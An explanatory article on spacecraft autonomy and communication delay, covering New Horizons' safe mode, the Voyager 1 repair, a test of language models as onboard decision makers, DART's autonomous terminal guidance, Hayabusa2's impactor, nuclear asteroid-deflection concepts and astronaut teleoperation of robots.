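On 4 July 2015, New Horizons' main computer was storing the nine-day flyby sequence in its permanent memory while compressing old data to make room for new pictures. The two jobs overloaded the processor, and its heartbeat signal stopped. The software switched to the backup computer and put the probe into safe mode because it was not yet in encounter mode. NASA blamed a "hard-to-detect timing flaw" in the commands and found no fault in the hardware or software.

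Nobody on Earth knew for almost four and a half hours. The times below are in US Eastern time, and those given for events at the probe account for the 4 hours and 24 minutes a signal took to travel between the probe and Earth.

| Event | At the probe | Earliest evidence on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| The flyby sequence begins to arrive | 4 July, 8:45 a.m. | 1:10 p.m. |
| The signal from the main computer stops | 9:30 a.m. | 1:54 p.m. |
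| The signal from the backup computer arrives | 10:47 a.m. | 3:11 p.m. |
| The first recovery commands arrive | 5 July, 8:04 a.m. | 12:29 p.m. |
| The probe is ready for the flyby sequence | 6 July, by 5:06 a.m. | 9:30 a.m. |
| The flyby sequence begins | 7 July, 8:00 a.m. | 12:24 p.m. |

Controllers last had a chance to prevent the overload at about 5:05 a.m. on 4 July, while they were still sending the sequence. Nothing had gone wrong yet, and they had no reason to stop.

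When the signal returned, almost 65 hours remained before the flyby sequence was due to start. That was enough time for seven signal round trips, but the team also had to write commands, test them on a simulator and allow time for the probe to carry them out. Bowman reports that this left room for four exchanges. The team planned to use three and keep the fourth in reserve.

The team approved a plan at 10:30 p.m. and sent the first commands at 3:40 the next morning. They brought the probe out of safe mode, checked that the original main computer was healthy, and switched back to it because it had a longer record of reliable operation. The probe was ready 27 hours early.

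The team had planned for this kind of trouble. Most of the essential observations started three days before the closest approach, and the team expected to need four days to recover from an unfamiliar fault, so they had set the sequence to begin seven days before the approach. They also had a procedure for joining the sequence partway through if they were late.

The mission's lead scientist gave up the observations planned for the next few days to concentrate on the repair. Notes from a NASA briefing in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (Lakdawalla, 2015) put the loss at 30 of 496 observations, none of them essential. He also said at the briefing that the team had saved all the data the computer had been compressing, but according to Bowman's later account, part of one data set was lost for good.

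The probe's simple response was enough because the flyby was still ten days away. The same overload could not have happened during the flyby, because the team planned no more writing to permanent memory by then. If another fault had stopped the main computer during the flyby, encounter mode would have returned the probe to its observations in about seven minutes, too soon for anyone on Earth to help.

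### Voyager 1: a repair with no deadline

Voyager 1's engineers had far more time to repair the memory failure of November 2023. The failure corrupted about 3 per cent of the memory in the computer that packages the probe's measurements for transmission to Earth, and the engineers traced the damage to a single chip.

The engineers could not repair the chip, so they moved the program code it had held. No free space in the memory was large enough for all of the code, so they divided it into pieces, stored these in different places, and updated the instructions elsewhere that referred to the old locations. A mistake could have made them lose more of the program, and they had to wait 45 hours for the result of each attempt.

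The engineers first moved the code for reporting the probe's condition. They sent it on 18 April 2024, and two days later received their first readable data in five months. By June, all four working science instruments were sending usable data again. Like Deep Space 1's managers, the engineers were wary of untested code, but they could test a small part before sending the rest.

Five months would have allowed about 80 signal exchanges, so the delay did not prevent a complicated repair. The probe had to keep its antenna pointed at Earth and carry out the commands it received. If the chip had controlled either of those functions, extra time might not have helped.

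### Policies calculated before launch

When a probe must choose before a reply can arrive, engineers can sometimes calculate the best choices in advance. A *policy* gives an action for every state that the software can recognise. To find the best policy, engineers work backwards from the end of the mission:

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)]

Here V(s) is the value of being in state s, and r(s, a) is the immediate benefit of taking action a. The sum adds the value of each possible next state s′ multiplied by its probability p.

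Suppose a buoy floating on a lake on Titan, Saturn's largest moon, is short of power. A day of full science earns 10 points but carries a 20 per cent risk that the buoy fails at the end of the day. A day of reduced science earns 6 points with no risk. On the last day, full science is better, so that day is worth 10 points. With two days left, full science is worth 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 points, and reduced science is worth 6 + 10 = 16.

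Running full science scores higher than saving power with three days left (24.4 points to 24), but lower with four days left (29.5 to 30.4). The buoy should therefore save power until three days remain and then run everything.

Engineers can check each line of this policy before launch, but its quality depends on their estimates. If the real risk is 10 per cent, the buoy should switch to full science when five days remain. Larger systems are much harder to check. If each of New Horizons' 170 rules could be either triggered or not, there would be about 10⁵¹ combinations. Engineers have to simplify such a system before they can check it exhaustively, as Havelund's group did with Remote Agent. A policy also lacks a good response to any situation its designers left out.

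### Language models as onboard decision makers

A language model, software trained on large amounts of text, can respond to a written description of a fault that nobody listed in advance. In March 2026, de Curtò and colleagues tested three language models as decision makers for spacecraft and underwater vehicles. They wrote ten cases, each with numbers describing the problem, the signal delay, the time available and a fixed set of actions. They gave each model every case six times, producing 180 answers.

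Llama-3.3-70B chose the right action in eight of the ten cases, Qwen3-A22B in six and DeepSeek-V3 in five. These scores are rough because there were only ten cases, and eight correct is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 50 to over 90 per cent.

In one case, the clocks in a swarm of tiny probes near Jupiter had drifted. Correcting them would take eight minutes and use more observing time than it saved, so the right choice was to leave them alone. Llama and Qwen both chose to correct the clocks, with a stated confidence of 0.92. In another case, DeepSeek kept a Titan buoy's science operations at full level although the buoy was 10 per cent short of power.

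The models' confidence averaged 0.84 for right answers and 0.82 for wrong ones, so a probe could not use it to decide when to wait for Earth. De Curtò and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several models instead. But in the clock case, two of the three models chose the same wrong action, so a majority vote would have selected it.

The test also left out the alternatives that engineers already use. Its only comparison was a rule that always chose the most cautious action, and this rule scored zero. The most cautious action was therefore never correct in the ten cases, so the test can't show whether a model would recognise when to enter safe mode. Because every case came with a list of possible actions, engineers could have calculated a policy for it beforehand. A fault that nobody expected would be a better test of what a language model can add.

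The models also ran in a data centre rather than on anything like a spacecraft's computer, and they answered over the internet in an average of 1.96 seconds. De Curtò and colleagues consider this fast enough for onboard use, but it doesn't show how fast the models would run on a radiation-resistant computer. Llama has 70 billion parameters and would need 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. By comparison, New Horizons has two 8-gigabyte data recorders, and at Pluto it had about 200 watts for the whole spacecraft.

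These scores are from models released between late 2024 and late 2025. The leading models of late 2026 are much better at multistep calculations, so they would probably make fewer mistakes like the one with the clocks. The study did not include them, and even if they scored higher, their answers would still be harder to check than the buoy's policy. Engineers could let a model propose actions and use fixed rules to block any that would break a power or temperature limit. Such rules might have stopped DeepSeek from overloading the buoy, but they would have allowed the clock correction, which wasted observing time without breaking any limit.

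## Striking an asteroid: DART, Hayabusa2 and plans for nuclear devices

Safe mode is of little use to a probe on course to hit an asteroid, because stopping the software does not delay the moment when the probe hits or misses. On 5 April 2019, the Japanese probe Hayabusa2 released an explosive charge that blasted a crater in the asteroid Ryugu. NASA's DART rammed the asteroid Dimorphos on 26 September 2022. These missions are the closest real cases to a weapon acting far from Earth, although neither was one. In both, people chose the target and approved the strike, and the spacecraft carried out the last part on its own.

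### Steering DART from Earth

DART (Double Asteroid Redirection Test) was a planetary defence experiment to measure how far a fast spacecraft could push an asteroid off its path by hitting it, in case astronomers ever find one heading for Earth. Its target, Dimorphos, is about 151 metres wide and circles a larger asteroid, Didymos, about 1.2 kilometres away. Neither threatens Earth. Astronomers timed Dimorphos's 12-hour orbit before and after the impact and found that DART had shortened it by about 33 minutes.

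Navigators at JPL steered DART for most of its ten-month flight. In the last month its camera photographed Didymos every five hours, and the navigators used the pictures to correct the probe's course and their estimate of the asteroid's orbit. DART would have missed without the corrected orbit estimate, according to Bellerose, Bhaskaran and colleagues (2023) in *Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART)*. The navigators had to bring the probe to within 15 kilometres of its aim point, with 67 per cent confidence.

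Fifteen kilometres is about 100 times the width of Dimorphos, so most of the aiming had to happen later. But the camera could not make out Dimorphos until 73 minutes before impact, and Bellerose and colleagues note that navigation from the ground usually takes a few hours of processing. That method would have been too slow even without any signal delay.

### From a picture to a course correction

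The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built DART, wrote software called SMART Nav (Small-body Maneuvering Autonomous Real Time Navigation) to fly the spacecraft during the *terminal phase*, the last four hours of the approach. The software repeated the same cycle about once per second. This account follows Rehm's *SMART Nav*, an APL feature published before the launch, and *DART Guidance & Control, System Performance, and Challenges*, by Richman, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues.

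Each cycle began with a picture from a camera whose field of view was 0.29 degrees wide, a little over half the width of the full Moon. When SMART Nav took control, DART was about 90,000 kilometres from its target and each pixel covered about 440 metres, so Didymos was less than two pixels wide.

The software then applied a *threshold*, which means it ignored every pixel darker than a set level. It joined neighbouring bright pixels into groups, which the engineers call blobs, and calculated the middle of each blob, its *centroid*. The usual formula weights each pixel's position x by its brightness b:

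centroid = Σ(b · x) ÷ Σb

If an asteroid lights up column 10 with a brightness of 30 and column 11 with a brightness of 10, its centroid is at column 10.25. Software can use the centroid to locate a dot of light to within a fraction of a pixel.

Next, SMART Nav had to tell the two asteroids apart. In principle it took the smaller of the two blobs, but the engineers foresaw many ways this could fail. A shadow across Didymos might split it into two blobs, or the pair might have a tiny, undiscovered companion. The software therefore followed each blob from picture to picture and accepted one as Dimorphos only if it lay in the region where Dimorphos should be. Chen, Jensenius and colleagues explain in *NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) SMART Nav* that the software first calculated this region from the asteroids' known orbits. Once it had a firm lock on Dimorphos, it used its own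 estimate of the asteroid's position instead.

A centroid gives only the target's direction relative to the camera. DART also carried a star tracker, a second camera used to determine which way the spacecraft was facing. Combining the centroid with the star tracker's reading gave the *line of sight*, the target's direction relative to the stars.

### Proportional navigation

Sailors have long known that if another ship stays at the same bearing while it gets closer, the two will collide. *Proportional navigation* uses this rule to steer a spacecraft into its target. The spacecraft needs no correction as long as its line of sight to the target is not turning. If the line of sight turns, the spacecraft accelerates sideways in proportion to the rate of turn.

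The rate also shows how large the miss would be. Suppose the target is a distance y to one side of the direction of flight, and y changes at a rate u. With t seconds left, the spacecraft will miss by M = y + u · t. If V is the closing speed, the angle to the target is about y ÷ (V · t). As t counts down, that angle turns at the rate

λ′ = u ÷ (V · t) + y ÷ (V · t²) = M ÷ (V · t²)

Proportional navigation sets the sideways acceleration to a = N · V · λ′, where N is a constant, often between 3 and 5. Substituting the rate gives a = N · M ÷ t², so the longer the spacecraft leaves an error uncorrected, the more thrust it needs to correct it.

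Suppose DART is heading for the centre of Didymos, 1,180 metres from Dimorphos, with 50 minutes to go. It is closing at 6,145 metres per second, so the line of sight to Dimorphos turns by about 20 billionths of a radian per second, and Dimorphos takes nearly four minutes to drift across one pixel. That drift is too slow to detect by comparing two pictures taken a second apart, so SMART Nav used a filter to combine many pictures into one estimate of the miss.

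A drift this small is easy to confuse with movement in the spacecraft itself. Tests in flight showed that heat was slightly warping the panels that held the camera and the star tracker, which changed the angle between them. This mattered because SMART Nav had no other way to measure direction. The error rose and fell with one heater, which switched on and off every 30 minutes. Richman and colleagues report that the engineers took more than 100,000 pictures in seven tests, then reprogrammed the heater to switch much faster, which steadied the alignment. Adams, Smith and colleagues (2023) say in *DART Mission* that this made a big difference to the probe's ability to hit Dimorphos.

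DART applied the proportional rule only intermittently. Its SMART Nav software could set when the thrusters fired and for how long. Before each correction, it weighed the expected miss distance against the uncertainty in that estimate, the time left and the remaining propellant. NASA's Deep Impact probe, which hit a comet in 2005, had used a simpler scheme of three corrections at preset times.

### The link with missile guidance

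SMART Nav uses older algorithms from Johns Hopkins APL's Air and Missile Defense Sector, according to Adams, Daly and colleagues (2021) in *The Future of Planetary Defense Begins with DART*. APL credits "decades of missile-guidance expertise" on its mission page. In an early design study, *Double Asteroid Redirection Test*, Atchison, Jensenius and colleagues describe proportional navigation as well known to missile engineers and expect the terminal phase to have "limited to no human oversight".

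Jensenius, one of the guidance engineers, told Rehm that the equations for shooting down an object look a lot like those for hitting an asteroid. But a missile is agile, can steer with fins, and usually arrives within minutes. DART had hours, no air to steer against, and thrusters that could accelerate it at only one ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity. Dimorphos could not change course to avoid it. DART borrowed its steering method from missile guidance, and people had chosen its target years before launch.

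### Ten thousand rehearsals

Nobody knew what Dimorphos looked like, so the engineers tested SMART Nav on asteroids they made up. They used *Monte Carlo* simulation, in which a computer runs the same event many times with randomly varied conditions. One program drew what the camera would see, and the flight software responded as if the pictures were real. The team varied the asteroids' brightness and gave them the shapes of potatoes, dog bones and rubber ducks.

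According to Rehm, the team simulated the terminal phase between 10,000 and 20,000 times, usually in batches of about 300. A fully detailed run could take 12 hours. In each early batch, either every run hit Dimorphos or every run missed, whatever the asteroid looked like. That pattern suggests errors in the software or its settings, since a few odd shapes would have produced a mix of hits and misses.

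As with Remote Agent's tests, a perfect batch of simulated runs could still be luck. If DART's true chance of missing were 1 per cent, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that 300 runs would all hit. More runs would not reveal anything the simulation left out, and an omission of this kind had been the problem with Schiaparelli's parachute model.

DART's engineers had an advantage over the designers of landers because they could test parts of their system in space beforehand. They pointed the camera at Jupiter and had SMART Nav treat the planet as Didymos and its moon Europa as Dimorphos. Europa came out from behind Jupiter much as Dimorphos would from behind Didymos. *NASA's DART SMART Nav* (Chen, Jensenius and Ericksen, 2023) describes how, after each flight test, the team corrected the simulation to match the real spacecraft and reran it to update the estimated chance of a hit. Shortly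 before the impact, the mission's lead systems engineer, Elena Adams, put that chance at 91 to 99 per cent if the camera could see Dimorphos, according to Space.com's *DART asteroid crash*.

### The last four hours

The times in this table are times at the spacecraft and come mainly from *Successful kinetic impact into an asteroid for planetary defence* (Daly, Ernst and colleagues, 2023). Each distance is the time left before impact multiplied by the impact speed.

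| Time (UTC) | Before impact | Distance | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19:09 | 4 h 5 min | 90,000 km | SMART Nav takes control |
| 22:01 | 73 min | 26,900 km | The software first detects Dimorphos |
| 22:24 | 50 min | 18,400 km | DART begins steering towards Dimorphos |
| 22:44 | 30 min | 11,100 km | Last chance for the team to take back control |
| 23:11:52 | 2.5 min | 930 km | DART stops steering and coasts |
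| 23:14:23 | 0.9 s | 5 km | The camera takes the last picture to reach Earth |
| 23:14:24 | 0 | 0 | Impact |

O'Shaughnessy, Adams and Smith explain in *Positioning for Intercept* that SMART Nav was meant to steer towards Didymos first and change targets about an hour before impact. Daly and colleagues describe the flight in the same way. But Chen and colleagues' analysis of the flight shows that DART did not manoeuvre until the software had locked on to Dimorphos. The same had happened in about 14 per cent of the simulated runs. DART spent the first three and a quarter hours of its autonomy coasting and taking pictures, probably because the last correction from Earth, a day before impact, had already put it on course for Didymos and left no error worth using propellant to correct.

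After that, the thrusters fired for about 60 per cent of the time until the final coast, or 28 minutes and 48 seconds altogether. The first manoeuvre lasted 10 minutes and 25 seconds.

DART's thrusters were weak, so an early lock mattered. Moving the aim point by 1,180 metres takes about 7 minutes of full thrust if the burn begins 50 minutes before impact. If it begins only 26 minutes before, DART has to thrust continuously until the final coast, a burn more than three times as long. A later start leaves too little time to move the aim point that far.

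DART coasted for the last two and a half minutes because firing its thrusters shook its long solar panels, which would have blurred the pictures scientists wanted of the surface. During the coast, shadows on Dimorphos broke the image into extra blobs, but these blobs could no longer affect the course.

The probe hit 25 metres from the centre of Dimorphos but less than 2 metres from the centre of its sunlit part. SMART Nav aimed for the sunlit centre because one side of the asteroid was dark and it could measure only what the camera could see. Most of the 25 metres therefore came from the choice of aim point rather than from steering error. This hardly mattered on an asteroid 151 metres wide, but it would matter more on a small target with one side in shadow.

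### What people could still have done

A signal took 38 seconds to travel between Earth and DART on the day of the impact, according to Gizmodo's *What to Expect If NASA's DART Spacecraft Misses the Asteroid*. In the 76 seconds of a round trip, the probe flew

6.145 km/s × 76 s ≈ 467 km

This distance is about 3,000 times the width of Dimorphos. Rehm's article uses a similar comparison to explain why nobody could steer the probe from the ground. That explanation is surely right for a person steering with a joystick.

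But engineers could predict DART's path along those 467 kilometres very well. Hitting the asteroid depended on sideways movement, and the thrusters could push DART only about 3 metres off its path in 76 seconds. A computer on Earth running the same software might therefore have been able to steer it. Mission computers needed about 8 seconds to process each picture, so the last correction before the coast would have relied on a picture taken nearly four minutes before impact, when each pixel covered about 7 metres of the asteroid. Steering from Earth would also have required an unbroken radio link for most of an hour, and would have worked less well for an asteroid farther away. Those seem better reasons for putting the software on board than the distance DART flew in 76 seconds.

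The spacecraft could in principle still accept course corrections from Earth. Richman and colleagues describe a simple switch that passed on commands from either the ground or SMART Nav, and the thrusters carried out both in the same way. Rehm writes that the team could take back control until half an hour before impact, after which the spacecraft was on its own in every scenario.

The engineers had prepared 21 contingency plans in case SMART Nav went off course. The last was for a miss. Controllers would have saved the data on board, conserved propellant and looked for another object to aim at, Adams said at a briefing reported in Tingley's *DART asteroid-smashing mission 'on track for an impact' Monday, NASA says* (2022). Adams said afterwards that the team had used none of the plans, according to Bartels's *'Terror and joy'* (2022).

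The half-hour limit is consistent with how weak the thrusters were. If the software had locked on to Didymos by mistake, DART would have needed at least 26 minutes to divert to Dimorphos, so a correction with less time left was impossible.

Calling off the strike would have been easier than rescuing it. To miss Dimorphos, DART had to move about 75 metres to the side. At full thrust, with an acceleration of 0.00098 metres per second squared, that takes

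√(2 × 75 ÷ 0.00098) ≈ 391 s

or six and a half minutes. With the light time added, an order to swerve could have left Earth as late as seven minutes before impact, if the team had prepared one and kept the switch available. The last human decision in practice came more than 20 minutes earlier, because of how the team had chosen to run the mission. Nobody had a reason to want a later veto over the destruction of a probe that NASA had built to be destroyed.

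### Hayabusa2's charge

Hayabusa2's controllers did not need to hurry, because the probe had reached Ryugu in June 2018 and could hover near the asteroid for as long as they liked. Instead, they had to protect the probe from its own impact experiment. Its Small Carry-on Impactor used explosives to fire a 2-kilogram copper plate into the surface at 2 kilometres per second, so that scientists could study what lay underneath. The probe had to be behind the asteroid when the charge went off, or fragments might hit it.

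Ryugu was about 306 million kilometres from Earth, so a signal took 17 minutes to travel between them. For most events, the Japanese space agency JAXA lists both the onboard time and the time at which the signal could reach Earth. The table follows JAXA's *Asteroid explorer, Hayabusa2, reporter briefing* (2019) and uses Japanese time. One slide gives 11:56 for the release of the charge, but the others give 10:56.

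| Event | On board | On Earth |
|---|---|---|
| The descent from 20 km begins | 4 April, 13:00 | 13:17 |
| The probe slows from 40 to 10 cm/s | 23:20 | 23:37 |
| Controllers let the descent continue | | 23:55 |
| Controllers make the final go decision | | 5 April, 09:57 |
| The probe releases the charge 500 m up | 10:56 | 11:13 |
| The probe releases a small camera | 11:14 | 11:32 |
| The charge explodes | 11:36 | 11:53 |
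| Controllers confirm the probe's condition | | 11:56 |

The controllers separately approved starting the descent, continuing it at 5 kilometres, and releasing the charge. At each stage they could still have held the probe back or recalled it with little loss, which DART's team could not do. The probe then armed the charge and switched to fully autonomous operation, as Davis (2019) describes in *Hayabusa2 Safe and Sound after Blasting New Crater on Ryugu*. The last live picture reached Earth incomplete at 10:21.

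An order sent at the go decision, at 09:57, would have reached the probe at 10:14 onboard time, 42 minutes before the release. In principle, the controllers could have changed their minds later, because an order to keep the charge had to leave Earth by 10:39 to arrive before the release at 10:56. This assumes that the probe would still have obeyed such an order after it became autonomous. JAXA's timeline has no further decision point before the release, so the go decision was the last human decision that JAXA planned. It came an hour before the release and 99 minutes before the explosion, both in onboard time.

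After the release, a timer on the charge ran for 40 minutes while the probe escaped. The probe fired its thrusters to move sideways 90 seconds after the release. At 6 minutes and 19 seconds it began to drop behind Ryugu, and at 14 minutes it stopped moving sideways. It released the camera at about 18 minutes and fired its thrusters again a minute later to retreat faster.

Controllers on Earth could not have fixed a failure in this sequence. If the burn at 6 minutes and 19 seconds had not happened, a new command could have arrived only about 40 minutes after the release, just as the charge exploded, because the signal's round trip took 34 minutes. If the first burn had failed, the spacecraft would have had four or five minutes for a late escape, even if the controllers had reacted instantly. In practice they had no such margin. Bad weather at JAXA's own antenna had forced them to use NASA's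 network, and Davis reports that some confirmations arrived late.

Once the probe released the charge, probably neither Earth nor the probe could have stopped the explosion. News of the release reached Earth at 11:13, and a signal had to leave by 11:19 to arrive before the explosion, so controllers would have had six minutes to see a problem and respond. But it is doubtful that the charge could receive a signal. JAXA's briefing describes radio antennas on the small camera, and controllers later sent that camera a command they called "Goodnight". For the charge, the briefing describes a timed explosion and mentions no radio.

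The charge could not correct its aim either. It fell freely from where the probe had left it, and JAXA expected it to hit within about 200 metres of the chosen point. DART kept measuring its error until shortly before impact, but Hayabusa2's controllers had to get the position right before the release. They placed the probe within about 10 metres of the intended position. A simple timer was enough because the asteroid was hardly moving relative to the probe and nothing else was likely to get in the way.

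### Proposals for nuclear devices

An impact like DART's can deflect an asteroid a few hundred metres wide, given years or decades of warning. For the largest asteroids, Adams and colleagues' 2021 article lists a nuclear explosion as the only technique that would work. A spacecraft would carry the device to a set distance from the asteroid and detonate it there. Nobody has flown such a mission, and the law on nuclear devices in space would restrict it.

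Several teams have studied using nuclear devices against asteroids. HAIV (Hypervelocity Asteroid Intercept Vehicle) is a concept from Iowa State University and NASA for asteroids discovered with little warning. HAMMER (Hypervelocity Asteroid Mitigation Mission for Emergency Response) came from NASA and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear warheads. It could either ram an asteroid or carry a nuclear device. In 2025 a NASA-led team worked out options for the asteroid 2024 YR4, including nuclear missions that could launch between late 2029 and late 2031. The asteroid then had about a 4 per cent chance of hitting the Moon in 2032, but observations in 2026 ruled out the impact.

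HAIV's designers expected onboard guidance to take over about two hours before arrival, much as SMART Nav did four hours before DART's impact. The detonation would also have to be automatic. Hayabusa2's method of setting a timer would not work on a fast approach, because people cannot predict the arrival precisely enough. JPL's navigators had to forecast DART's flight time to within three seconds, in which DART travelled 18 kilometres. Controllers on Earth can therefore authorize the explosion, but a device that must go off at a set distance from an asteroid has to measure that distance itself.

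Arming is a separate step that controllers on Earth could still command. JAXA armed Hayabusa2's impactor only after the final go decision. A nuclear mission could also wait, keeping the device unarmed through launch and cruise to make an accident near Earth less dangerous. But if controllers waited until a two-hour terminal phase at Ryugu's distance, they would have time for only three complete exchanges of signals, and a failed arming command could use up one of them before anyone knew.

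Human control over a nuclear device would probably depend more on how well controllers can see the asteroid when they last get to decide than on how much data the spacecraft can exchange with Earth. DART sent a picture every second until it was destroyed, and an order to arm or disarm a device is much smaller than a picture. Suppose a spacecraft with DART's speed and camera accepts an order to disarm until the moment of detonation. At DART's distance from Earth, the newest picture that could prompt such an order would show an asteroid the size of Dimorphos about 66 pixels wide, and a controller could easily check that it was the right one. At Ryugu's distance, the picture would date from 34 minutes before the detonation and show the same asteroid two or three pixels wide. The controller could still cancel the explosion but would have little new information on which to base the decision.

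Designers would also have to decide what the device does if it loses contact with Earth. They could require a final command before it explodes, so that a lost signal prevents the explosion, or have it explode unless controllers cancel, in which case a lost signal would leave them unable to stop it. Requiring a command is plainly safer for a test on a harmless asteroid. If an asteroid is going to hit a city, failing to explode could be the worse outcome, which makes exploding by default easier to defend.

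In the United States, only the president can authorise the use of a nuclear weapon, so the engineers would not make that choice alone. NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office studies ways to deflect asteroids and helps coordinate the government's response, but it cannot release a nuclear device. The spacecraft would have to launch months or years before reaching the asteroid, so one president could approve the launch and leave the arming order to a successor.

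## Astronauts as nearby controllers

The machines described so far received their commands from Earth, but space agencies have also studied moving the controllers closer. A crew orbiting the Moon or Mars could steer robots on the surface with a delay of less than a second and would not have to land.

### The case for control from orbit

In *Human Space Exploration and Human Space Flight*, Lester and Thronson (2011) ask how far away a robot can be before the delay spoils an operator's sense of being there. They compare the round-trip delays that people accept in other activities.

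| Activity | Round-trip delay |
|---|---|
| Feeling an object through a control that pushes back | about 0.1 s or less |
| Telephone calls, recommended maximum | 0.15 s |
| Remote surgery, for many surgeons | 0.3 s |
| Online games, when they become unpleasant | 0.3–0.5 s |
| Precise remote surgery, with proper training | 0.5 s |
| Flying armed military drones | 1–2 s |

One proposed limit on the round-trip signal delay for direct control is a few tenths of a second. That rules out controlling equipment on the Moon from Earth, but just allows control from L1 or L2, points on either side of the Moon near which a spacecraft can stay with little fuel. L1 is 61,500 kilometres from the Moon, so the round trip takes 0.41 seconds. A signal from Deimos, the outer moon of Mars, would reach the Martian surface and return in 0.13 seconds.

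In the steering model from the first section, an operator at L1 could correct up to 90 per cent of the visible offset per second without overshooting, compared with 14 per cent from Earth. But L1's 0.41-second delay is four times the delay that Lester and Thronson give for working by feel, so by their figures L1 suits driving better than delicate handling.

They mainly compare an astronaut in orbit with one on the ground in a stiff suit and thick gloves. They cite an estimate that a suited astronaut would work about 5 times as fast as a robot controlled with a delay of many seconds, and about 25 times as fast as one on Mars controlled from Earth. The robot is the same in both cases, so the longer delay alone accounts for the fivefold difference. A better robot would narrow the gap further. This is a good argument against landing people to do work a robot could do, but it doesn't settle whether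 anyone needs to leave Earth.

### K10: three astronauts and a rover in California

NASA tested control from orbit in the summer of 2013, when three astronauts on the International Space Station (ISS) took turns operating K10, a four-wheeled rover at a NASA centre in California. The signals went through relay satellites, so the round-trip delay was 0.5 to 0.75 seconds, according to Fong, Bualat and colleagues (2014) in *Testing Astronaut-Controlled Telerobotic Operation of Rovers from the International Space Station*. That is slightly longer than the delay from L1 or L2.

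The astronauts rehearsed building a radio telescope on the far side of the Moon. Chris Cassidy surveyed the site, Luca Parmitano had the rover unroll three strips of plastic film that stood in for antennas, and Karen Nyberg finished the job and photographed the film for tears and kinks. Each had an hour of training and about two hours at the controls. Parmitano first ran every deployment plan with the film dispenser off, to check that the rover could drive it.

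K10 carried out prepared plans and avoided obstacles by itself. The astronauts watched and sent single commands when they wanted to intervene. The plans took up 23 to 34 per cent of the time in each phase, and the single commands took up 6 to 24 per cent. The crew completed 38 of the 42 plans. They rated their workload between 1 and 3 on a ten-point scale, where 3 means enough spare capacity for any extra task they wanted.

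These results provide little evidence about the sense of direct control that interests Lester and Thronson, since nobody steered K10 continuously. NASA also did not run a session with a longer delay for comparison. Fong and colleagues expect that ground equipment would increase the round-trip delay between Earth and a lunar rover to 10 or 20 seconds in practice, which would make a nearby crew more useful. But engineers could reduce the delay from ground equipment without sending a crew.

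### Rollin' Justin: from avatar to co-worker

*The Robot as an Avatar or Co-worker?* (Lii, Riecke and colleagues, 2018) describes how the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested two levels of command with robots of nearly the same design. In KONTUR-2, a project with Russia in 2015 and 2016, two cosmonauts on the ISS controlled robots in Germany with a joystick that pushed back when the robot touched something. They used a humanoid robot to handle a beach ball and shake hands with people on the ground. The direct radio link had a round-trip delay of 20 to 30 milliseconds, but it worked for only about 10 minutes in each 90-minute orbit, while the station was above the antenna's horizon.

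The later tests, with a humanoid robot called Rollin' Justin, used relay satellites, which raised the round-trip delay to about 820 milliseconds but allowed sessions that could last for hours. A crew in low Mars orbit would face a similar choice between a very short delay and long periods of contact.

In 2017 and 2018, five astronauts used a tablet computer, without joystick control, to command the robot Rollin' Justin as it worked in a mock Martian solar farm. An astronaut tapped an object in the live video and chose from a short list of actions, such as cleaning a solar panel. *Continued Advances in Supervised Autonomy User Interface Design for METERON SUPVIS Justin* (Schmaus, Leidner and colleagues, 2019) explains how the robot drew up the list. For every known object, it stored templates that each gave the conditions an action needs, its expected result and the movements involved. The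 software looked for actions whose conditions were met. When the astronaut chose one, the software worked out the movements and tried alternatives if its first solution was physically impossible.

The four astronauts in the first two sessions completed every task, including some they had never practised, but mission control helped by removing irrelevant commands from the list and updating the on-screen hints as they worked. Controllers on Earth could not do this quickly for a crew at Mars. In the third session, in August 2018, Alexander Gerst worked largely without contact with the ground team, according to DLR's *So far and yet so near* (2018).

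All four astronauts in the earlier sessions asked for more levels of command. They wanted to give the robot a whole mission in one order, and to move its hand directly when it couldn't solve a problem.

### Surface Avatar: changing levels during the work

In Surface Avatar, a series of tests run by DLR and ESA between 2022 and 2025, six astronauts could choose a task from a screen, drive a robot with a joystick, or move its arm with a hand controller that reproduced the forces on it. *System Architecture and Design Considerations for the Humanoid Robot Rollin' Justin* (Bauer, Köpken et al., 2025) gives a round-trip delay of about 0.8 seconds, far above the limit that Lester and Thronson set for working by feel. Delayed force feedback can make the arm shake because the operator's hand has already moved by the time each force reaches it. The control software therefore tracks the energy passing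 between hand and robot, and adds damping when the delay would introduce more energy than the operator supplied. This keeps the arm stable, but the operator still feels each contact late.

Switching levels can be hazardous. If Rollin' Justin is holding something when the astronaut takes over its arm, the hand controller may be open while the robot's hand is closed, and the robot could drop the object. To prevent this, the software locks the robot's hand until the astronaut deliberately unlocks it.

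The 2025 session also tested a way for astronauts to take over from the robot in the middle of a task. *Enhancing Scalable Autonomy Space Teleoperation with User Intervention During Task Execution* (Manaparampil, Köpken and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which the hand controller gently guides the astronaut's hand along the robot's planned movement. The robot continues that movement unless the astronaut pulls away, in which case it follows the astronaut's hand.

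In that session, on 24 July 2025, Jonny Kim commanded four robots. Spot, a four-legged robot, searched for sample containers by itself, and when it failed to grip one, it detected the failure and tried again. Kim used both preset commands and direct control to have Rollin' Justin carry the containers to a lander, according to ESA's *Human minds, robotic hands*. He steered a rover's arm to clear a boulder from a cave and to set down Bert, a smaller four-legged robot.

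The ground team had secretly arranged for one of Bert's legs to jam. Kim had Bert try different ways of walking and rated them until it could walk on three legs, then drove it into the cave with the joystick. DLR's *Marching towards Mars* (2025) reports that Kim finished all the tasks, including the optional ones, in two and a half hours. Bauer and colleagues report that the six earlier sessions were also completely successful.

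The record is impressive, but the conditions were favorable. The robots worked at a site their engineers had built, mostly with objects they already knew, and people could have walked over to help. Kim did not know about the jammed leg, but the team that chose the fault knew that Bert could learn a new gait.

### What a shorter delay saves

The better a robot handles whole tasks, the less its operator needs a short delay. Schmaus and colleagues present this as an advantage of their system, which can work over slow and unreliable links, but the reduced need for a short delay also weakens the case for sending the operator into space.

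Suppose a job takes 40 commands, and the operator must see the result of each before choosing the next.

| Operator and robot | Round-trip time | Total wait for signals |
|---|---|---|
| Earth to the Moon | 2.6 s | 1 min 44 s |
| L1 to the Moon | 0.41 s | 16 s |
| Earth to Mars, nearest | 6 min 12 s | 4 h 8 min |
| Earth to Mars, farthest | 44 min 35 s | 29 h 43 min |
| Deimos to Mars | 0.13 s | 5 s |

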